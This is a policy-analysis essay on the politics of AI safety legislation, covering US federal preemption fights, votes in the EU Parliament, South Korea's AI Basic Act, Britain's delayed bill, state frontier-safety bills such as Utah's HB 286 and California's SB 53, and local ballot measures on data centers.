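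The June draft's restriction on state laws would have lapsed after three years, but the summary of the July bill mentions no end date. The state laws it would displace are the safety laws, so a state could keep its rules on chatbots for children but lose its rules on catastrophic risk. Safety advocates would have to give up the state laws they had won in exchange for a federal one. Trump's Commerce Department would write the federal law's detailed rules and issue its emergency orders, although state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce its reporting and audit duties.

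On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released a new summary that changed the federal law from a ceiling to a floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. It can be hard to decide which law is more protective, for example if the federal law required one audit a year and a state required two but let companies choose auditors with financial ties to them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Trahan has not yet published bill text that could settle it.

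The change removes much of what the other side was getting. A federal law appeals to the industry because it would mean one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, said on December 1 that the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". If the federal law is only a floor, a company could face federal duties and fifty sets of state duties on top. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

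Disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws can defeat a bill that most members want. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, 70 support compulsory audits. Of those, 38 will vote only for a bill that leaves stronger state laws alone, 22 will vote only for a bill that sets a single national rule, and 10 will accept either. Another 15 members dislike audits but would accept them in return for a single national rule. The bill that leaves stronger state laws alone gets 38 + 10 = 48 votes, and the bill with a single national rule gets 22 + 10 + 15 = 47, so both fail. Leaving the clause out would not help, because stronger state laws would still stand. If most of the 38 are Democrats and most of the 22 and the 15 are Republicans, the roll call will look like a party fight over safety, even though 70 members support the audits.

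After the election, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats in January, so Trahan could lose 41 of them and still reach 218 without Republican votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. A floor therefore makes sense for getting a bill through the House. But it makes the bill harder to get through the Senate, where she needs at least four Republicans, and past the White House, which has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

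Preemption doesn't divide the parties as neatly as this suggests. Lieu said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, opposes broad preemption but told the same December 1 panel as Schruers that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A bargain is probably possible near that position, with federal rules for catastrophic risk and state rules for everything else. The July bill came close, but safety advocates didn't trust that its federal half would be strong.

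### A safety caucus with rival bills

On November 19, the day Trahan announced her floor, a group of House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group that can't hold up or advance a bill, but it can brief members, endorse proposals and bring sponsors together. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads the new one with Moran and Don Beyer. In announcing it, Whitesides complained that people in Washington too often present the choice as doing nothing or banning AI, a one-axis view that he intends to disprove.

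Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called this notable given the White House's steadfast opposition to regulation. Counting the three co-chairs, 8 of 29 are Republicans. Overriding a veto takes about thirty House Republicans, so even if all eight return in January and vote together, they would supply roughly a quarter of the Republican votes a safety law might need.

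Most of the disagreements described above also exist within the caucus. Its members include Obernolte and Trahan, as well as Lieu, who wants shutdown powers and a floor for state laws, and Gottheimer, who wants mandatory NSA reviews. Casar, Khanna and Ansari, who support bans or pauses, also joined, although Whitesides launched the caucus to promote "targeted" measures.

Much of the disagreement is about which part of the government should be in charge. The four bipartisan bills would each give the main role to a different one: the Energy Department, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department or the NSA. Trahan said in September that she wanted safety work in Commerce, where the public can see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Gottheimer, who is also a Democrat, has proposed almost the opposite because the NSA's staff can handle secrets, so this disagreement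 does not follow party lines.

Because four agencies are involved, several committees are too, and each chair would like to write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership on December 1. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee. Disputes over jurisdiction could stall safety bills in 2027 even without partisan division or opposition from the president.

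### Whether one worry crowds out another

People who worry about catastrophe complain that Congress gives data centers, jobs and child safety attention that it should give to loss of control, while people who worry about the harms AI is already causing complain that loss of control takes attention from those harms. Comparing these complaints requires knowing what kind of attention each group means.

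The first complaint has better support in congressional votes. The data center provisions have reached the Senate floor, but the safety bills have not. The White House's March framework did not address loss of control. When the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) officially opposed blocking state AI laws, it cited faulty facial recognition, deepfakes and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Those are strong reasons to defend state laws, but none concerns severe harm from advanced AI.

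That pattern doesn't prove that other issues are crowding out safety. A bill on electricity prices may move faster because it is easier to write, or because it fits an existing debate about permits. Crowding out would mean that safety bills would have advanced without those issues, and Trump's opposition alone makes that doubtful. Safety is also no longer a minor topic, since most of the leading proposals that AP described in early December were about it. These safety proposals covered federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and kill switches.

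The reverse complaint, that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms, is usually about news coverage and public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were generally much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks.

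This is good evidence that an ordinary reader can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about a legislature, where floor time is limited and a committee's staff can negotiate only so many bills at once. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of coverage.

The experiments don't address a more specific version of the reverse complaint, which is about a legal trade. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the June draft would sacrifice current and future state laws that protect children, civil rights and consumers and get nothing in return, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If Congress canceled state laws against discrimination in exchange for audits of frontier models, concern about catastrophe would have harmed people facing present dangers.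 The July bill mostly met Haworth's objection by preserving state rules on minors and on how companies use AI. Lieu objected more broadly to the June draft, saying "there's a lot of issues it does not cover", according to Legis1. Meeting that objection would take a bill that goes beyond safety, which would give more people a reason to oppose it.

The two sets of worries may conflict when Democrats negotiate with Trump. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House framework, though that could make it hard to convince voters that a bill covers all their concerns. Trump might sign a law on children, electricity bills and copyright, and members of both parties could then say they had regulated AI. Voters who can't follow the details would have little reason to ask for more.

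Gottheimer has proposed a different order for the next Congress. Its tasks would include child protection, jobs, chips and rogue agents, but he would begin with national security and critical infrastructure. On that schedule, the first safety concern to reach a floor vote would probably be misuse by terrorists and hostile governments, which Republicans already discuss as a defense issue, while a law on loss of control would have to wait.

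## What happens in countries with more than two parties

The leaders of two parties control the floor time that a safety bill needs in Congress. If competition between two parties also reduces the AI debate to one dimension, legislatures with more parties should have debates with more dimensions, and in some of them a party should have taken up the issue of severe harm. This would fit the rule that democracies tend to have about one more party than issue dimensions. Countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish how the number of parties affects the debate, but it can show whether the American pattern also appears in countries without two-party competition.

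### Speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches by members of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include Kenya, India, Brazil, Japan, the United States and most of Western Europe. Chueri and Törnberg used multilingual word lists to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. Google's Gemini, a language model, then read each one in the original language, without seeing what kind of party the speaker belonged to, and kept the 5,317 that connected AI to jobs, wages, skills or working conditions. It labeled each of these by whether the speaker treated AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and by what the speaker wanted government to do.

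To check the model, a person labeled 538 speeches by whether they were about AI and work, and the model's labels matched 97.8% of the time. A second person labeled 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were hard to classify, and the model's labels matched 85.8% of the time.

Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were about enabling or investing in AI, 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% were about training. Only 2.3% were about compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income, although earlier research on automation had led political scientists to expect such proposals.

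| Party family | How its speakers described AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and investment equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives | An opportunity in at least 80% of speeches | Investment |
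| Radical right | An opportunity, almost as often as conservatives | Investment |

The radical left was the main opposition. Radical-right speakers took no separate position and, like other right-wing politicians, talked about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. The radical right could have become a rival opposition, because earlier studies found that workers whose jobs might be automated are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

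Governing parties were also more favorable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for party family, country and year. This gap was smaller than the one between the radical left and other parties.

Chueri and Törnberg conclude that the party families "line up along a single dimension" from enabling AI to regulating it, which is very close to the accelerate-regulate axis. On this evidence, having more parties gives voters more positions on that axis but doesn't add a second one. Someone who wants strict limits on AI at work has a party to vote for in many countries, but not in the United States.

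The way the researchers placed the parties may hide a second dimension, though. On one side of their chart, a party family's position is the share of its speeches that call for regulation minus the share that call for investment. A party that calls for regulation in 60% of its speeches and investment in 60% scores zero, and so does a party that calls for each in 20% and mostly talks about training. The first party resembles the voter who wants AI to be fast but tested, yet it gets the same score as a party that wants little of either. Each of the seven points is also an average over many countries, which tends to hide differences between parties.

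A more serious limit is that the study covers work and leaves out catastrophic risk. The largest share of talk about regulation, 36.1%, concerned copyright, the media and creative workers. Another 27.2% concerned protecting people from losing their jobs. If there is a separate line of conflict over loss of control of AI, these speeches wouldn't show it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Parliament is a good place to look for extra dimensions. Its members come from 27 countries and sit in political groups, which amount to between six and seven parties by the effective-number measure. In March 2024 it approved the AI Act, which bans social scoring, limits police use of facial recognition, regulates high-risk uses such as hiring software, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce severe risks and report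 serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A legislature with many parties therefore made some safety measures compulsory, but it voted on them in one package with the rest of the Act.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act. According to its press release *AI Act*, the changes postpone some obligations, remove overlapping rules for machinery and ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The postponement applies to high-risk uses and does not affect the duties on the most powerful models.

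The table uses official roll-call records that HowTheyVote.eu compiles in *Artificial Intelligence Act* for the 2024 vote and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* for the 2026 vote. Each cell shows the group's most common choice.

| Group | Politics | AI Act, March 2024 | Changes to it, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | Radical left | 72% against | 76% against |
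| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 91% for | 76% for |
| Socialists and Democrats | Center-left | 99% for | 88% for |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 90% for | 84% for |
| European People's Party | Center-right | 97% for | 99% for |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Right | 64% for | 83% abstained |
| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots for Europe (2026) | Radical right | 77% for | 66% abstained |
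| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Radical right | Did not exist | 100% abstained |
| Whole Parliament (for, against, abstained) | | 523, 46, 49 | 423, 57, 174 |

Group membership predicted members' votes much better in 2026 than in 2024. For the 2024 vote, guessing that everyone supported the Act gets 95 people wrong, and guessing that each member made their group's most common choice gets 78 wrong, only 18% fewer. For 2026, the same two guesses get 231 and 101 wrong, which is 56% fewer. Party predicts the attitudes of members of Congress to AI about as well. Two votes on different texts are weak evidence of a trend, but the radical right had gone from mostly supporting the Act to voting differently from the center.

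The European Parliament groups that withheld support for the 2026 changes to the AI Act did so for opposite reasons. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports that the European Conservatives and Reformists abstained because they thought the changes did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots and the Sovereign Nations group also thought the changes too small, while the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act at all. These positions fit on a single scale, with supporters in the middle and critics at both ends. The list of yes votes alone could give the false impression that the radical left and the radical right agreed on AI.

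The model behind NOMINATE would also give a misleading picture of the vote. If the changes had failed, the stricter original deadlines would have stood, so a member who wanted lighter rules should have preferred the changes. But 135 members of the three groups furthest to the right abstained, which was a safe protest because the changes were certain to pass. NOMINATE treats abstentions as missing votes, so the June 2026 vote would look like a near-consensus with The Left opposed.

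Pisonero Hernández reports that the Greens and The Left both opposed reopening the Act and welcomed the ban on nudifier apps. Yet 76% of the Greens voted for the package, and 76% of The Left voted against it. The two groups seem to have agreed on both questions but disagreed about which mattered more, and no ranking of members from strict to lenient can capture that disagreement.

Votes on separate amendments would reveal more, but the majority allowed few of them. Parliament never voted on the amendments from the Conservatives and Reformists, because most members had already settled on the compromise. In an earlier fight in 2023, the center-right tried to let police track people by their faces in real time in emergencies such as child abductions. The socialist Petar Vitanov accused it of backtracking on civil liberties, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban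 Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*. A liberal who dislikes burdens on business may also dislike face tracking by police, so amendment votes on such questions can divide people who agree on rules for companies, as the vote on warrants did in the US House.

### South Korea's near-unanimous law

In South Korea, by contrast, two parties dominate the National Assembly. In December 2024 the Democratic Party and the conservative People Power Party held more than 90% of its 300 seats, and the effective number of parties was about 2.2. On December 26 the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

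The AI vote came three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly had since impeached him, and the day after the vote it impeached the acting president too. Although the parties were deeply hostile to each other, they did not extend their conflict to AI, which shows that two-party competition doesn't turn every AI law into a partisan dispute.

The Act, which took effect in January 2026, both promotes and regulates the industry. The government must support research, data centers and training. Companies must label AI-generated content and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, must also assess and reduce risks over the model's life and set up a way to respond to safety incidents. The law is roughly "fast but tested,"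 and it came from a legislature with barely more parties than the US Congress.

Enforcement of the tests is weak, however. A company that ignores an order to comply can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Kill Switch Act in the United States would allow fines a thousand times as large for each day of noncompliance. South Korea's government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff would probably suspect a pseudo-consensus here, since 260 members agreed on a weak tool and nobody yet knows how they would vote on a strong one. Like the 99–1 vote in the US Senate, this near-unanimous vote also doesn't show how many dimensions the debate has.

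### Britain's missing bill

Britain's 2024 election produced about 4.8 effective parties by vote share but only 2.2 by seat share, because the country elects the House of Commons by plurality. Labour won 411 of 650 seats with a third of the vote. Its manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

By the autumn of 2026, Labour had changed prime ministers, from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham, and had still not introduced the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes frustration in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, about the delay. Deadlock between the parties can't explain it, because Labour can pass a law without votes from other parties, and Britain has no filibuster or presidential veto.

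The pressure for legislation comes from several parties:

1. (A ban) In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of the two houses asked Burnham to support it.
2. (A kill switch) Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the Lords, proposed a power to halt a runaway system before it damages critical infrastructure. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes this as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.
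3. (A regulator) In November a Commons committee of seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats published Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which calls for an AI safety and security law.

The seventy or so signatories are only about one in twenty of the members of both houses. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, drafted the bill for the ban, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course on AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities. This test is narrower than Sanders and Casar's list of abilities, if a system needs only one ability on their list to qualify. But the bill would also let the government restrict "precursors"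 to superintelligence, which could include much ordinary AI development.

The committee's report is probably the better sign of where a cross-party majority might form. The committee argues that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it, so safeguards have to keep pace with adoption. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security bill*, an article from the Society for Computers & Law, lists the powers the committee wants for a new regulator. The regulator could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay a release and suspend a service. The committee wants these safeguards to apply during development, which would cover accidents like the Hugging Face breach.

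The government called the ban the wrong approach and rejected the kill switch. It controls most of the Commons timetable, and bills from individual members rarely become law without its help. Agenda control can therefore stall a safety bill even in a parliament with a strong cross-party campaign, much as it can in Congress.

Burnham's own words are closer to the campaigners' than to Trump's. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to do significant harm, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan to seek international agreement on human control, openness about risks, and independent checks while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At home he created a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies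 to be transparent. Whether Labour counts as standing for safety depends on whether its leader's support is enough, because the party has not yet brought a law to a vote.

Disagreement inside the government may explain part of the delay. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. American bills are also divided between loss of control and the many other worries about AI, but in the UK a single party has to make that choice.

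### Explanations other than the number of parties

Being in government explains some of this better than the number of parties does. Labour promised binding rules in opposition and has put them off in office. The Conservative government before it hosted the world's first AI safety summit in 2023 but declined to legislate quickly. Ministers have to answer for growth and want to buy AI systems for public services, which gives them reasons to welcome AI that their opponents lack. Chueri and Törnberg found the same tendency across the 33 parliaments they studied, but they can't tell whether taking office changes a party's views or whether countries that like AI elect parties that like it.

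The American pattern could partly be an example of this, since Republicans hold the presidency. The British record suggests that a Democratic administration might also delay the safety laws that Democrats now propose.

Having a domestic AI industry might also help explain why some countries' politicians are more optimistic about AI. In Chueri and Törnberg's study, speakers in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly toward treating AI as an opportunity, while those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the most inclined to see it as a threat. The United States builds many of the leading models and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, whereas none of the four wary countries has a leading AI developer. The number of parties explains the split poorly, since Germany and Belgium both have many but are on opposite sides. Chueri and Törnberg warn against reading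 much into national rankings, because parliaments record debates differently.

France doesn't fit an industry explanation well. Its members might have been expected to welcome lighter European rules because the country has Mistral, one of Europe's best-known AI developers, but only 7 of the 73 who voted in June 2026 supported the changes, and 57 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French liberals and socialists largely abstained, breaking with most of their groups. Members on the right abstained because they wanted lighter rules, while others may have wanted stricter ones, so the French total can't show what effect Mistral had. The liberal and socialist abstentions do show that nationality can divide a group, much as state interests divide American parties over data centers.

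Industry also seems to affect politicians more than the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found the weakest preference for safety over innovation in India and China, and they suggest this may be due to large AI sectors and an earlier stage of development. But the United States has a larger AI industry than either, and its public still preferred safety, unlike its government.

Parties in multiparty systems bargain in ways that parties in a two-party system mostly don't, and this can work for or against safety. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted its opening position on the changes to the AI Act by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In June, after a deal with national governments, support was 146 votes lower. Many of the right-wing members who abstained in June had probably voted yes in March and disliked what the deal left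 out. The party split on the final vote came partly from the terms of that deal and partly from settled views about AI.

Bargaining can also give a small party influence it would not have under American election rules. The AI safety party from the earlier example, with 12% support everywhere and no seats in Congress, would get about 12 of 100 seats under proportional representation. If the two largest parties had 44 and 40, either could form a majority with the safety party, which could ask for compulsory tests in return. The two large parties could also govern together and ignore it.

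No such party has much influence in any parliament that Chueri and Törnberg studied, and none of their seven party families covers one. The main obstacle is that few voters rank the issue first, which a different voting system does not change. In one survey, 1% of Americans named AI as their top issue. A 1% share of the vote would normally win no seats in Germany, where a party needs 5% to enter parliament. It is enough for a seat in the Netherlands, which has 150 seats and almost no threshold. The Dutch Party for the Animals won two seats in 2006 and has stayed in parliament ever since, although few voters rank its cause first.

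## States and several regulators as separate routes

Changing the voting system does little for an issue that few voters put first. Unbundling, which means deciding one issue separately from others, addresses that problem more directly, because people answering a question about one issue don't have to rank it against the cost of living. In the United States, this could happen in many places, including the fifty state legislatures, separately elected offices, specialized agencies and local ballots. Several of these took up AI while Congress was deadlocked.

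### Why a separate decision can change the result

Besley and Coate's study compares elected and appointed electricity regulators. In most states the governor appoints the commissioners who set prices. Few people would vote against a governor over their electricity bill, but the electric company cares a lot about prices and can help the governor's campaign, so the governor has a reason to appoint commissioners the company likes. Where voters elect the commissioners, prices are the main issue, and a candidate who sides with the company has little else to win votes with.

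Besley and Coate compared several decades of electricity prices and found that households paid less in states that elected their regulators. Few states switched systems during that time, so the comparison is mainly between states, and those that elect commissioners are concentrated in the South and the Great Plains. Low prices also aren't always good policy, since a company that earns too little may neglect its power lines.

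In a more recent example, Georgia voters elected two Democrats in November 2025 to a state utility commission that had been entirely Republican. The election followed a series of increases in electricity bills and a debate over who should pay for the power that data centers use. Each Democrat won more than 60% of the vote in a state that Trump had carried a year earlier. Turnout was low and Democrats did well across the country that night, but with margins that large, the two probably won votes from many people who vote Republican for other offices.

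In *The Unbundled Executive* (2008), the political scientist Christopher Berry and the law professor Jacob Gersen extended the idea to the whole executive branch. They imagined voters directly electing separate officials to run education, agriculture and even war, each with full authority over that subject. A president who mishandles AI can still win reelection by managing the economy well, because voters have only one vote to cast on both. An official responsible only for AI could not make up for that failure with success on another issue.

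Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes a way to separate an issue from the party divide without a new election. The book found that a small group of officials and companies who agree with each other often controls a subject for years. Opponents who keep losing there look for another institution with the power to decide. In the 1950s one federal commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, with the support of a congressional committee. Opponents took their case to the courts, state utility commissions and other committees. As more institutions became involved, press coverage shifted from progress to danger, which brought in still more institutions. Utilities stopped ordering new reactors after 1978, although rising costs were also a major reason.

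California's regulation of robotaxis shows both the drawbacks and the benefit of dividing authority. Robotaxi companies needed permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco, over the city's objections. One of the three commissioners in favor had been a lawyer for Cruise. Less than three months later, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. Satisfying two agencies takes longer than satisfying one, and a narrow agency may fill its posts from the industry it regulates. But the Department of Motor Vehicles could stop Cruise's cars soon after the commission had approved their expansion.

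Low turnout can also let interest groups decide elections for narrow offices. In *Imperfect Union* (2009), Berry studied thousands of special-purpose local governments, such as library and water districts. Few people vote in their elections, so groups with a direct stake have a lot of influence, and Berry found that taxes were higher where more of these governments overlapped. If 10% of voters chose an AI commissioner, the winner might be the candidate backed by AI companies or by people who want to ban AI.

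### Utah's frontier bill

Utah is a good test of whether a state can decide on frontier safety separately from the national party contest, because Republicans run the state and it already had a specialized agency. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how that agency, the Office of AI Policy, lets companies try new products under customized oversight while officials study where the state needs rules.

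In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, the Republican who later won a state senate seat, introduced HB 286. The text in Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as the federal FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ operations, and places most duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to

1. publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control,
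2. publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model,
3. report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger, and
4. report every three months on the risks of models they used internally.

Fines would have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Employees who reported dangers could have sued a company that punished them.

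The bill also required a child protection plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. It therefore combined a politically hard issue with an easy one. Fiefia said in the floor debate that a teenager had learned from a chatbot how to end his life, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) had recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent.

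The bill never left the House, although news reports have said it died in the state Senate. The House put it on hold on February 5, which Utah legislators call "circling" a bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). UPR reports that Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, made the motion. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo to the Senate's Republican leader, called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo is dated February 12, a week after the hold. According to the advocacy group Better Utah's tracker, the bill went back to the House Rules Committee on March 3 and expired there.

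The memo therefore can't explain why the House first set the bill aside, which may have been a routine delay, but it probably explains why the bill never came back. Melissa McKay, whose Child First Policy Center had supported the bill, told Axios that the memo caused enough confusion and disagreement to doom it (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). House speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill.

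The memo gave no reasons, so it isn't clear whether the White House objected to the frontier rules, the child protection rules or both. Trump had promised in his executive order on state AI laws to leave child safety alone. AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that Dan McCay, the state senator whose seat Fiefia was seeking, complained that the bill went beyond child safety to whistleblowers and public disclosure of risks, and said it would have driven Utah out of AI innovation.

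Some Utah Republicans who defend state power over AI distinguish between how people use it and how companies build it. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate leader who received the memo, was one of 62 Utah legislators who signed Fiefia's 2025 letter against the federal moratorium. He told Deseret News (2025) that the moratorium was meant to stop "foundational regulations", which restrict the technology companies can develop, and that Utah's laws did not do this. HB 286 would not have stopped anyone from building a model, but it did put duties on developers, so a legislator could consistently defend Utah's right to regulate chatbots and oppose the bill. The safety bill was not the only one to fail. BillTrack50 (2026) shows that a separate bill on companion chatbots was also among the bills the House had not passed.

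Other Republican states had similar experiences. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis's bill on parental controls and the use of people's likenesses passed the state Senate by a wide margin, but House speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. AP reports that the administration's resistance stalled bills in Louisiana and Missouri. Because legislative leaders control which bills come to a vote, the president needed to persuade only a few of them rather than most members.

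Many Republicans objected to the pressure. In a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026), Republican state lawmakers wrote that they were "deeply concerned" about attempts to make Utah abandon the bill. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, defended state authority over AI, and The Salt Lake Tribune reported in September that he wanted whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, two of the main things HB 286 would have required.

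Fiefia beat McCay in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AI was central to his campaign but may not have been a main reason he won. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), the political scientist Damon Cann attributed the result to Fiefia's popularity and energy, a wish for change, and resentment over McCay's part in designing a new state flag. Cann saw a much clearer AI effect in another race that night, saying that Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, would almost certainly have won easily if not for a data center project. Fiefia's victory is good evidence that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, but it is weak evidence that voters reward frontier safety bills.

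### The votes in Democratic states

Votes on California's SB 53 became more partisan as the bill became stricter. In May 2025, when the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, the state Senate passed it 37 to 0. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists all ten of the chamber's Republicans among the yes votes. In July, according to the California Assembly's analysis, an Assembly committee added requirements for developers to publish safety information and, from 2030, to undergo yearly independent audits. The final version dropped the audits but kept the publication and reporting duties. It passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

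The Senate's eight no votes are close to the number of Republican senators, so most Republicans there probably turned against the bill once it placed real duties on companies. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff would expect this of a pseudo-consensus. But at least three Republicans, including Diane Dixon, were among the 59 Assembly members who voted yes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

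New York's RAISE Act drew broader support. It passed the state Senate almost unanimously in June 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists one Republican, Tony Palumbo, among its sponsors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after getting changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires the largest developers to adopt safety protocols for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report dangerous incidents to the state.

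These votes show less partisan conflict than there is in Congress, but they were also easier to cast. Democrats had large majorities in both states, so Republicans could support or oppose the bills without changing the result. Both legislatures also voted before Trump declared his opposition to state AI laws in a December 2025 order.

Colorado, which Democrats also control, weakened its AI law. The 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by software that makes important decisions, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements," Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado's case shows that Democratic control doesn't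 guarantee strict rules when companies and the federal government apply pressure, but it doesn't show that frontier laws will weaken in the same way, because the Colorado law was about discrimination.

| State | Party in control | Proposal | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Republican | HB 286, frontier safety and child protection | Committee, 8–0 | Expired in the House, March 2026 |
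| Florida | Republican | Parental controls and use of people's likenesses | State Senate, by a wide margin | House speaker refused to hold a vote |
| California | Democratic | SB 53, frontier safety | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Law since September 2025 |
| New York | Democratic | RAISE Act, frontier safety | State Senate, nearly unanimous | Signed in December 2025 |
| Colorado | Democratic | Replacement of the 2024 AI Act | Passed both chambers | Signed in May 2026, weaker than the original |

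### What voters decide when they vote on one thing

Local ballot measures in the November elections let voters oppose data centers without abandoning their party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 such measures, Stan reports. Most Republicans who opposed a local data center had still voted for Republican candidates.

The score exaggerates how much the country agrees. Opponents usually put these measures on the ballot, and they had little reason to do so where they expected to lose. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some banned data centers while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Cato thinks local communities should make these decisions, but objects to treating the results as support for a national ban.

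Nobody has held an equivalent vote on frontier models. According to Cato, data center measures were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. A town can use its power over land to keep a data center out, but it has no comparable power over software that a company trains elsewhere. California wants its own law, SB 53, to survive federal preemption. According to the summary in Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), that law cancels any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

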